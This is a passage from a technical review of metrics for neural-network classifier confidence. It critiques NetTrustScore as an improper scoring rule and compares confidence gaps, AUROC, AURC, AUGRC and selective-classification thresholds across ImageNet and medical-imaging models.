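The paper doesn't make clear whether images should be grouped by the network's answer or by their label. The choice can change which class scores higher. In the ten-image example, average trust is 0.64 for cats and 0.82 for cars when grouped by label, but 0.75 for "cat" and 0.65 for "car" when grouped by answer. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) groups by label in its main example. Grouping by answer would be more useful to someone who sees the network's answer but doesn't know the label.

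Either way, the weighted average covers every image once. With both exponents at 1, the trust values of the right answers add up to n₁·C1 and those of the wrong answers to n₀·(1 − C0). Dividing the total by n gives:

NetTrustScore = a·C1 + (1 − a)·(1 − C0)

This reproduces the published scores for two of the ImageNet networks:

- ResNet-50: 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 = 0.777 (published as 0.776)
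- MobileNet-V2: 0.687 × 0.845 + 0.313 × 0.507 = 0.739 (published as 0.739)

The small discrepancy for ResNet-50 is consistent with rounding.

ResNet-50 therefore has the highest NetTrustScore of the four networks even though it has the smallest confidence gap. With its own accuracy but MobileNet-V2's two confidence averages, it would have scored 0.763, so its accuracy accounts for about 0.023 of its lead over MobileNet-V2. Its higher confidence on right answers adds 0.032, and its higher confidence on wrong answers subtracts 0.018. ResNet-50 gives three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a uniform increase in confidence raises its score.

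### Results for single classes

All four networks had low average trust for the ImageNet classes "screen" and "monitor". For "screen", ResNet-50's trust density had two peaks, one of them at very low trust. Wong and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 gave some extremely untrustworthy answers in this class even though it had the best overall score. They suggest looking for what the images that received those answers have in common.

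Hryniowski and colleagues did a similar analysis for "monitor", separating ResNet-50's right and wrong answers. The trust scores for wrong answers had two peaks. One was at very low trust, where the network was confidently wrong, and the other largely overlapped with the peak for right answers. "Screen" and "monitor" can describe the same object, so some of these errors may be reasonable answers that don't match the label, though the curves can't show how many.

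An average can also hide large differences between networks. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same average trust for "hammer", but MobileNet-V2's values were concentrated at both extremes, while more of ShuffleNet-V2's were in the middle.

To find particular confusions, Hryniowski and colleagues introduced the trust matrix, which gives the average trust for every combination of label and answer. They used it to show that ResNet-50 was highly confident when it confused "street sign" and "switch". The matrix could help researchers decide which images to inspect, whether or not the overall score is useful.

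### Why the score rewards certainty

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. If the network gives it confidence c, its expected trust with both exponents at 1 is:

p·c + (1 − p)·(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·c

This is a straight line in c. It slopes upwards if p is above one half, so the best confidence to report is 1, even if the answer is only 51% likely to be right. If p is below one half, the best confidence is 0, or as close to it as the softmax allows. Reporting p itself is best only if p is 0, 1 or exactly one half.

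The Brier score uses squared differences instead, and its expected value for the same answer is:

p·(1 − c)² + (1 − p)·c² = (c − p)² + p·(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p. Statisticians call a score "proper" if reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score is proper and NetTrustScore isn't. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected values are:

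| Reported confidence | Expected trust (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The Brier score also satisfies both premises about trust, because it gets worse as confidence rises on a wrong answer or falls on a right one. So someone who accepts the premises could use it instead. The problem comes from making the trust score linear in confidence, which the premises don't require.

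*Insights into Fairness through Trust* (Wong, Hryniowski and Wang, 2020) tested a network that predicts whether credit card customers will default. Its accuracy was 0.709, its C1 0.734 and its C0 0.665, giving a NetTrustScore of 0.618. The paper calls the network "quite overconfident", partly because average trust was much lower for wrong answers than for right ones. But the network's mean confidence was about 0.714, almost exactly its accuracy. With only two classes, confidence can't be below 0.5, so trust is always at most 0.5 for a wrong answer and at least 0.5 for a right one.

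If the same network had given every answer 100% confidence, its right answers would have scored 1 and its wrong answers 0, for a NetTrustScore of 0.709. A softmax temperature close to zero would have this effect without changing any predictions. The score would rise by 0.09, even though the network's average overconfidence would rise from almost zero to 0.29.

Complete certainty doesn't always raise the trust score. It would lower ResNet-50's from 0.776 to 0.756, because a network with a thousand classes gives many answers that are less than 50% likely to be right, and low confidence scores higher on those.

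### How accuracy enters the score

When mean confidence equals accuracy, as it does for any calibrated classifier, C1 = a + (1 − a)·G and C0 = a·(1 − G). Putting these into the formula for NetTrustScore gives:

NetTrustScore = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − G)

A wider gap raises the score, but accuracy can easily matter more. A calibrated classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence has no gap, yet it scores 0.82. A calibrated classifier that is right 80% of the time needs a gap of 0.44 to reach the same score, even though its confidence is then far more useful for identifying wrong answers.

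Below 50% accuracy, the effect reverses. The product a(1 − a) is largest at one half, so in this range a calibrated classifier with a fixed gap scores higher when it gets fewer answers right. A thousand-class network that guesses at random and gives every answer 0.1% confidence has perfectly appropriate confidence and scores 0.998, far above ResNet-50, even though its answers are useless.

The Brier score shares this weakness when it compares only softmax confidence with correctness. The random network would get 0.001, which is almost perfect. A multi-class version avoids the problem by adding the squared errors for all the class probabilities, with a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. It gives the random network 0.999, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

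### Can other exponents fix it?

Wong and colleagues describe their metrics as "by no means perfect", but they wanted metrics that people could understand and calculate often enough to notice when a deployed network becomes less reliable. NetTrustScore needs only the confidences and the correct labels, and its two ingredients are easy to explain. Users can also adjust the exponents, and Wong and colleagues suggest increasing β to penalise overconfidence more for clinical decisions, where confident mistakes can harm patients.

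Increasing β reduces the penalty for going from 50% to 100% confidence on a wrong answer. A wrong answer with 100% confidence scores 0 for any positive β. One with 50% confidence scores 0.5 when β is 1 and 0.25 when β is 2, so the extra confidence lowers the score by 0.5 in the first case but only 0.25 in the second. In the credit card example, the network's actual score would fall from 0.618 to at most 0.57, while complete certainty would still score 0.709.

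Exponents below 1 work better, because trust then falls steeply as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the confidence with the highest expected trust is:

| α | β | Best confidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 72% |

No pair of positive exponents makes honest reporting best for every answer. At the best confidence between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score is zero. For that to happen at c = p, the exponents must satisfy:

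α·p^α = β·(1 − p)^β

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they can be equal at only one value of p. Very small exponents bring the best confidence close to p, but they also push most trust values towards 1, which makes the score much harder to read. With both exponents at 0.1, a correct answer with 50% confidence gets a trust score of 0.93.

Wong and colleagues recommend using NetTrustScore to pick candidates for deployment, so a network can be picked because its confidence is exaggerated. The incentive to exaggerate confidence matters less if nobody uses the score to choose a network or a temperature.

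### Uses in medicine and elsewhere

*Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (Ma, Xi and colleagues, 2022) used question-answer trust to compare networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It averaged this score over the 200 test images from patients with the disease and left out the 200 from patients without it. The last column of the table shows what each network would have scored with 100% confidence in every answer.

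| Network | Cases found | Trust score | Score with complete certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 190 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| Swin-B, 30 epochs | 184 | 0.943 | 0.920 |
| Swin-B, 200 epochs | 190 | 0.963 | 0.950 |

Swin-B, a vision transformer, missed 16 cases after 30 epochs, compared with ResNet-50's 10, but had a higher trust score. ResNet-50 could have had the higher score if it had simply assigned full confidence to every prediction. Swin-B's result after 200 epochs is stronger, because it found as many cases as ResNet-50 and its score is higher than full confidence alone could produce.

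The calculation may contain an error, though. With two possible answers, a missed case can contribute at most 0.5. Swin-T, a smaller transformer in the same paper, missed 19 cases, so its score can't be above 0.9525, but the paper reports 0.954.

Leaving out healthy patients also means that a network that called every X-ray positive with complete certainty would get a perfect score. The omission probably made little difference in this comparison, since neither ResNet-50 nor Swin-B raised any false alarms. *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) also scored only the positive images. Adding a stage of training on unlabelled images raised the share of cases found from 87.0% to 93.5%, and the trust score from 0.918 to 0.952. Finding more cases tends to raise the score by itself, so the higher score doesn't show that confidence became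 more appropriate.

Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*, chose NetTrustScore because it is simple, quick and easy to interpret. They tested a system that finds doubtful answers on corrupted images, asks a person for the correct labels and retrains the network. Their formula gives every class equal weight, however many images it has, which would raise the ten-image classifier's score from 0.717 to 0.726.

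Because NetTrustScore needs correct labels, Bravo-Rocca and colleagues found the doubtful answers with a different measure, also called a trust score. It divides an image's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class, so a low value means the image looks more like another class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses "trust scores" for this kind of comparison with neighbouring examples, and warns that differences between scanners can make them misleading. *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models*, which is about diagnosing an eye infection, uses a different trust score, based on whether the pixels that most influenced a correct answer are clustered around the damaged area. The more accurate models did worse on this score.

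## Comparing the gap between models of different accuracy

In the comparison of four ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than MobileNet-V2 but had a smaller confidence gap. Its average confidence on incorrect answers was 7.2 points higher. Wong and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 was "significantly more overconfident" when wrong and described MobileNet-V2's wider gap as desirable.

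If "overconfident" just means having a higher C0, the conclusion is true by definition. But some of the 7.2 points may come from ResNet-50's higher accuracy. A more accurate network should be more confident overall, and its confidence can't rise only on correct answers, because the network can't perfectly separate them from incorrect ones.

### Splitting up the 7.2 points

The earlier formula C0 = m − a·G becomes more useful here after adding and subtracting accuracy:

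C0 = a + (m − a) − a·G

The first term is accuracy, the second is average overconfidence, and the third, a·G, depends on the gap. From MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50, accuracy rises by 6.9 points and average overconfidence by 0.5. The third term also rises, by 0.2, but it is subtracted, so C0 rises by 6.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 7.2 points.

The same calculation works for the other two networks. Each row shows how many percentage points higher ResNet-50's C0 is and where the difference comes from.

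| ResNet-50 compared with | Difference in C0 | From accuracy | From average overconfidence | From a·G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | +5.0 | +11.1 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | +6.3 | +9.5 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

ResNet-50's mean confidence on incorrect answers (C0) is 5 points higher than MobileNet-V1's, but its overall mean confidence is closer to its accuracy. Someone who judged overconfidence by C0 alone would wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 is the more overconfident network.

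This split depends on what is held constant, though. The 6.9 points were calculated with a·G held constant as accuracy rose. If the gap itself had stayed at MobileNet-V2's 0.352, a·G would have grown with accuracy, and the higher accuracy would have raised C0 by only 4.5 points. Average overconfidence would still add 0.5 points, and the narrower gap would add the remaining 2.3. Accuracy explains most of the difference either way, but up to a third may come from ResNet-50's narrower gap. The narrowing is only about two standard errors, so that third could be partly chance.

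### What a calibrated classifier would do

As shown earlier, a classifier whose mean confidence equals its accuracy has C1 = a + (1 − a)·G and C0 = a·(1 − G). These formulas can serve as a benchmark. With a gap of 0.32, close to ResNet-50's, they give:

| Accuracy | C1 | C0 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 76% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.65 |

All three classifiers have the same gap and none is overconfident on average, yet C0 rises by 20 points from the first row to the last. A classifier with 95% accuracy would need a gap of 0.53 to keep C0 at 0.44.

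A real network's C1 and C0 each differ from this benchmark by exactly m − a, which is about 5 points for both MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50.

The benchmark uses the gap as an input, so it can't show how wide the gap should be for a more accurate network. In the earlier example of a network that tells cats from dogs using a single number, the gap widens with accuracy. Changing the distance between the cat and dog averages, while keeping the network calibrated, gives a gap of 0.07 at 69% accuracy, 0.16 at 84% and 0.23 at 98%. The gap also widens with accuracy across the three small networks that Wong and colleagues tested. If that trend continued to ResNet-50's accuracy, its gap would be about 0.40, and with the same average overconfidence its C0 would be about 0.51 instead of 0.565.

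This is the strongest argument for Wong and colleagues' interpretation. But it relies on extrapolating a line through three points to a much larger network of a different design, and the differences between those points are close to the sampling error.

The benchmark also helps to explain why C0 rose from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 to MNIST in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments. Between CIFAR-100 and MNIST, C0 rose by 20 points and accuracy by 19. The AUROC also rose, from 87% to 93% to 97%, so confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on the easier tasks, despite the higher C0.

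Accuracy explains some steps better than others. From CIFAR-10 to MNIST, accuracy rose by 3.3 points and C0 rose by 6. The extra 2.7-point rise in C0 could easily be chance, since the MNIST average covers only 169 errors.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring much higher confidence on errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained networks to label the parts of speech in a text. The network for Twitter posts had an error rate of 12.6% and a C0 of 69%, while the one for newspaper articles had an error rate of 3.7% and a C0 of 71%. Accuracy was 8.9 points higher on the newspaper articles, but C0 was only 2 points higher because average overconfidence was lower, a·G was larger, or both.

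### Errors on different images

Another problem with comparing C0 between two networks is that the two averages cover different images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that any change to a classifier's answers also changes which of them count as errors.

The ten-image classifier from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose an improved version keeps every confidence the same but gets photograph 10, the least confident error at 0.44, right. Suppose a worse version also keeps every confidence the same but gets photograph 9, the least confident correct answer at 0.58, wrong.

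| Photographs right | C1 | C0 | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 96% |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 69% |

Mean confidence is 0.80 in every row, so it matches accuracy only in the version with eight right answers. That version also has the narrowest gap and the worst AUROC. Correcting a low-confidence error moves a low value from C0 to C1.

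If more accurate networks mainly correct the errors they were least sure of, their remaining errors will tend to be confident. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, report this pattern for two families of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Larger networks made fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors had high confidence. Part of the evidence is a fall in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well confidence identifies errors. This part is weaker than it looks because the score's chance level equals the error rate, so the score tends to fall as accuracy rises even if confidence is no worse at identifying errors.

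ResNet-50's mean confidence was 7.4 points higher than MobileNet-V2's on the same 2,500 photographs, so different errors can't fully explain its result. If ResNet-50 had given each photograph the same confidence as MobileNet-V2 and only corrected some answers, the two means would have been equal.

Someone with both networks' individual answers could separate the two effects by sorting the photographs into four groups: those both networks get right, those both get wrong, those only the first gets right, and those only the second gets right. The shared errors are the same photographs for both networks, so the photographs can't explain a difference in average confidence on them.

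It would still help to compare confidence on the photographs that both networks get right. If ResNet-50 is more confident on those by a similar amount, its confidence may be higher everywhere, as it would be with a lower softmax temperature. If it is more confident mainly on the shared errors, that would support Wong and colleagues' interpretation. However, confidence on the shared correct answers may already be close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. A ranking avoids this problem. For each network, one can use the same pairs of photographs, one that both networks get right and one that both get wrong, and calculate how often the first has higher confidence.

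Comparing the two networks on photographs that both get wrong has limitations. The networks may give different wrong answers to the same photograph, and these photographs are more likely to have a doubtful label. The comparison also leaves out photographs that only one network gets right, which account for the difference in accuracy. Wong and colleagues published only averages, so their paper doesn't contain the data for this comparison.

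Jaeger and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier that made very different numbers of errors, small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The SVHN dataset consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Test set | Accuracy, convolutional | Accuracy, transformer | AUROC, convolutional | AUROC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
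| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 98.8% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| iWildCam | 76.0% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 80.4% |

Across all six datasets, they judged the two kinds of classifier to be about equally good at ranking. They added that the transformer's task may have been harder because it made fewer detectable errors. On CIFAR-10, it made about 124, compared with 565 for the convolutional network.

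They also found that rounding can distort AUROC, mainly for very confident networks. Computers usually store confidences with 32 bits, which rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. This happened to 82% of the transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. The resulting ties lowered its AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%, while the convolutional network's stayed at 93.7%, so rounding reversed the comparison. Storing the numbers with 64 bits largely avoids the problem. Rounding barely affects the confidence gap, since it changes each confidence by less than a ten-millionth.

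### A survey of 523 classifiers

Four networks are too few to show how accuracy usually relates to confidence. Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. They measured AUROC and ECE but not the gap, so their results are only indirect evidence of how the gap varies with accuracy.

AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Overall, it was almost unrelated to accuracy (their rank correlation was 0.03). A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the classifiers in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was also close to zero. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated, but the survey doesn't support that as a general rule.

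Within families of similar designs, the correlations were often strong, but some were positive and others negative. In this table, a positive number means that the more accurate models in a family tended to have better ranking or calibration.

| Family | Classifiers | Accuracy and ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
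| ViT, best training methods | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 | −0.98 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

Many families have fewer than ten members, and the members usually share most of their training method, so the individual correlations are rough. But the correlations for the XCiT and DLA families are almost exactly opposite, which makes it hard to argue that higher accuracy by itself improves or harms confidence. The survey gives no general reason to expect the more accurate of ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 to rank its answers worse.

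The training method seems to matter more. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training method. Distillation, which trains a network partly to imitate another network's class probabilities, improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset, or using partly labelled data. In the XCiT family, higher accuracy was associated with worse ranking among the ordinary networks but better ranking among the distilled ones.

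Students often had much better AUROC and ECE than their teachers, so a teacher didn't need good confidence estimates itself. In one method, the student was a smaller version of the teacher, made by removing some of its parts. This student still improved, though apparently on only one of the two measures, while removing parts without distillation brought no improvement. Galil and colleagues don't know why distillation helps. It may help because a teacher's probabilities show which images are ambiguous, information that is missing from a single label, but this would not easily explain why teachers with poor confidence estimates work so well.

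A subset of vision transformers also stood out. The best, ViT-L/16-384, had an AUROC of 88.5%, and transformers from this subset beat other networks of the same size on both ranking and calibration. Transformers with nearly the same design but different training did not do as well.

Galil and colleagues looked for the cause in the training settings. Pretraining on a larger dataset didn't seem to be the cause, since it raised AUROC by only 0.16 points on average in eight matched pairs, and one successful group had no such pretraining. The successful methods all processed 4,096 images per step, while the others processed 2,048 or fewer. They identified this as the only remaining possible cause, though not a very convincing one.

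In their own table of seven training methods, the successful and unsuccessful methods differ in at least two other ways. All four unsuccessful methods used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and blends their labels, and none of the three successful ones did. CutMix resembles mixup, which lowered AUROC in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so it seems a more plausible cause than batch size. The successful methods also all used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and the unsuccessful ones didn't. The seven methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but training the same transformer with and without CutMix would be a straightforward test of CutMix's effect.

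### Can AUROC reward lower accuracy?

The ten-image example suggests that a network could improve its AUROC by getting more answers wrong. Ding and colleagues raised this objection using a real network, a 100-layer DenseNet that was 95.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. They marked its least confident correct answers as wrong without changing any confidences.

| Answers changed | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
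| 0 | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 98.1% |

AUROC improves with every step, although each step only adds mistakes. Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC fairly compares confidence scores only when they are for the same set of answers. The same objection applies to the confidence gap, because it widens in the ten-image example when the classifier gets photograph 9 wrong.

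Galil and colleagues reply that the altered networks are unrealistic. A real network that changed its answer would almost certainly change its confidence too, because both come from the same logits. They also argue that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement. If someone kept changing answers until every correct answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, a user could tell from the confidence which answers were right and act on those without risk.

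The second argument is unconvincing. Above the threshold that separates the altered network's right answers from its wrong ones, both networks give the same answers, so a user could apply that threshold to the original and get the same error-free results. The original would also be right about some of the photographs below the threshold. Ding and colleagues designed the example so that the original is at least as accurate at every threshold.

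Galil and colleagues have stronger counterevidence in their survey of 523 classifiers. If AUROC mainly rewarded low accuracy, the less accurate classifiers should have scored higher, but the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The effect that Ding and colleagues describe therefore doesn't dominate among real classifiers. It could still influence particular comparisons, since a correlation near zero can hide opposite trends, as the table of families shows.

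AUROC measures how well a network's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. It can't show which of two networks to use, because it leaves out how many answers are wrong.

### Scores that include accuracy

Ding and colleagues proposed using the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, to compare networks with different accuracies. To draw the curve, a tester accepts answers in order from most to least confident and plots the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of all answers accepted (the coverage). AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the DenseNet experiment, AURC rose as accuracy fell, by 38% in total. Jaeger and colleagues also recommended AURC because it reflects both a network's errors and how well its confidence detects them.

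For the same reason, AURC tends to favour accurate networks. If confidence carries no information, the risk is 1 − a at every level of coverage, so AURC is 1 − a. With perfect ranking, the risk is zero until the coverage reaches a, and then it rises as the wrong answers come in. The average is:

best possible AURC = 1 − a + a·ln(a)

Of the two imagined models from earlier, Model A, which is 95% accurate and has no ranking ability, has an AURC of 0.05, while Model B, which is 40% accurate and ranks perfectly, has an AURC of 0.23. Model A scores much better, even though only Model B's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its errors.

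Galil and colleagues found a similar conflict between real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than the transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not exceed 95% accuracy at any confidence threshold, while the transformer did so whenever it answered fewer than half of the images. A user who needed more than 95% accuracy and relied on AURC would choose the wrong model.

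Excess AURC adjusts for accuracy by subtracting the best possible AURC for a network's accuracy from its actual AURC. Galil and colleagues show that this doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. They compare two hypothetical models, one 20% accurate and the other 80% accurate, that each assign the same confidence to all their answers. Neither model can rank its answers, so a pure ranking score should be the same for both, but their excess AURCs are 0.32 and 0.18.

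*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem with AURC, which gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error on the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, because it raises the risk at every level of coverage and raises it most at low coverage, where few answers are accepted.

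Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of by the number accepted. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½·(1 − a)²

This score is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Improving either AUROC or accuracy while holding the other fixed lowers the score. For the three versions of the ten-image classifier, it is 0.090 with six photographs right, 0.075 with seven and 0.070 with eight. The most accurate version therefore has the lowest, and best, score despite its poor AUROC.

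Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. In one case on CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking. The other method scored worse because of a few highly confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

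AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking, as its designers intended. Model A scores 0.025 and Model B scores 0.18. Lower is better, so AUGRC also puts Model A ahead, even though Model A's confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. That result is reasonable for someone who wants good performance averaged over all levels of coverage, but it would be wrong for the investor who only acts on the most confident predictions.

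A more accurate network doesn't always score better. On SVHN, the transformer that Jaeger and colleagues tested was 1.2 points more accurate than the convolutional network but ranked its answers worse, and the gain in accuracy was not quite enough to make up for this. The transformer's AURC was worse, at 0.0055 compared with 0.0049, and the AUGRC formula gives 0.0035 for the transformer and 0.0034 for the convolutional network.

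### How psychologists correct for accuracy

Researchers who study metacognition, which includes people's ability to judge their own answers, have the same problem. A person may seem better at recognising mistakes only because the task was easier. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tests 17 measures of this ability, including the confidence gap under another name.

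Across three sets of experiments with 970 participants, the gap between confidence on correct and incorrect answers was an average of 1.8 standard deviations wider on easier versions of a task, and AUROC also rose strongly. *The future of metacognition research* likewise notes that AUROC corrects for a general tendency towards high or low confidence, but not for task performance.

To correct for this, Rahnev calculated the gap expected from a person's performance. The calculation assumes that people base both their answers and their confidence on a noisy internal signal, like the single number in the cat and dog example. Dividing the observed gap by the expected one removed most of the effect of difficulty, leaving an effect of −0.2 standard deviations. Subtracting the expected gap overcorrected, leaving −0.55. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that ratios depend less on task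 performance than differences do, though neither is fully independent of it.

A similar ratio could be useful for classifiers, but the expected gap would be harder to calculate. The experiments used tasks with two possible answers, for which a single noisy signal is a reasonable model. A network with a thousand classes can divide its confidence among them in many ways, and different assumptions about how it does so would give different expected gaps.

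### How to read a comparison

For two classifiers with published values of accuracy, C1 and C0, the following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Check that both classifiers had the same test images, the same classes and the same kind of confidence.
2. Calculate mean confidence for each, using m = a·C1 + (1 − a)·C0, and subtract accuracy. This shows which is more overconfident on average. A higher C0 alone doesn't.
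3. Split the difference in C0 into the parts due to accuracy, average overconfidence and a·G. If most of it comes from accuracy, the higher C0 is weak evidence of a fault.
4. Compare the difference between the gaps with its sampling error before trying to explain it.
5. If the logits are available, choose a temperature for each classifier on validation images so that mean confidence matches accuracy, and measure the gaps again on the test images. This removes differences that exist only because one classifier's confidences are higher overall.
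6. If the individual answers are available, compare AUROC on all the images, and then compare confidence on the images that both classifiers get right and those that both get wrong.
7. To choose a classifier, use a measure that counts its errors. If the required accuracy or coverage is known, compare the classifiers at that point. If it isn't, AUGRC is a reasonable summary.

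## Using confidence to accept or reject single answers

C1 and C0 describe a classifier's answers as a group, but someone using the classifier has to decide about one answer at a time. Usually, the system accepts an answer if its softmax confidence is at or above a set threshold. Otherwise, it rejects the answer and passes the image to a person or a slower program. Researchers call this selective prediction or selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot trace the definition to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow.

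### Coverage and selective risk

The table shows coverage (the share of answers accepted) and selective risk (the share of those that are wrong) for the ten photographs from earlier, at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
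| 0 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

These are points on the risk-coverage curve. Risk usually rises with coverage, but here it falls as coverage goes from 60% to 70% because the one added answer is correct.

Rejecting low-confidence answers can greatly reduce errors on real test sets. Galil and colleagues show the risk-coverage curve of an 18-layer ResNet that is about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. At 80% coverage, its selective risk is about 0.5%, so the 8,000 accepted answers contain about 40 errors, compared with about 500 in the whole test set.

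### Two classifiers with the same gap

Suppose two networks, P and Q, each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Their confidences are:

| Answers | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 600 right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 300 right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75 wrong | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 25 wrong | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Both have C1 = 0.92, C0 = 0.60 and a gap of 0.32. A threshold treats them very differently:

| Threshold | P: accepted | P: risk | Q: accepted | Q: risk |
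|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0 | undefined | 25 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 0% | 625 | 4.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 0% | 925 | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 10% | 925 | 2.7% |

A user can accept 900 of P's answers with no errors. No threshold brings Q's risk below 2.7%, and raising the threshold increases the risk because the 25 confident errors are rejected last. Q does better at a threshold of 0.50, which still rejects its other 75 errors.

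A formula for selective risk shows why C0 can't settle the matter. If r is the share of right answers that pass the threshold and w is the share of wrong answers that pass it, then:

selective risk = (1 − a)·w / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

Suppose a user of a 90% accurate classifier wants a threshold that accepts 80% of the right answers, with at most 1% errors among the accepted answers. The threshold can then accept at most 7.3% of the wrong answers. Whether it meets that limit depends on the upper tail of confidence among the errors, meaning the most confident few per cent. Lowering the confidence of all the other errors would reduce C0 and widen the gap without changing the selective risk at that threshold.

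The averages that Wong and colleagues published for ResNet-50 put only a loose limit on how many of its errors have high confidence. Its average confidence on errors (C0) is 0.565, so anywhere from none to 63% of them could have a confidence of 0.9 or more. We therefore can't tell from ResNet-50's higher C0 whether it would make more errors than MobileNet-V2 at the same coverage.

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, propose a rule that uses a single wrong answer to set the rejection threshold for each class. They average the softmax outputs of the class's correct answers to get a centre, then find the wrong answer closest to it. The system rejects any answer farther from the centre than that error. This is very cautious but also fragile, since one mislabelled image near the centre could make the system reject almost every answer in the class.

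### How much coverage real classifiers reach

Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers. For users who need high accuracy, the best result came from a vision transformer that was 99% accurate at 47% coverage. It would answer for 470 of every 1,000 photographs and get about five of those wrong. At 80% coverage, it was 95% accurate. Only vision transformers exceeded 30% coverage at 99% accuracy.

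EfficientNet-V2-XL has high overall accuracy, but no confidence threshold raised its accuracy on accepted answers above 95%. Its curve looks like Network Q's. At low coverage, raising the threshold increases its risk.

Cattelan and Silva found that they could repair this without retraining the network or changing any of its answers. They used the score mentioned earlier that divides the largest logit by a measure of the logits' overall size. It takes three steps to compute:

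1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
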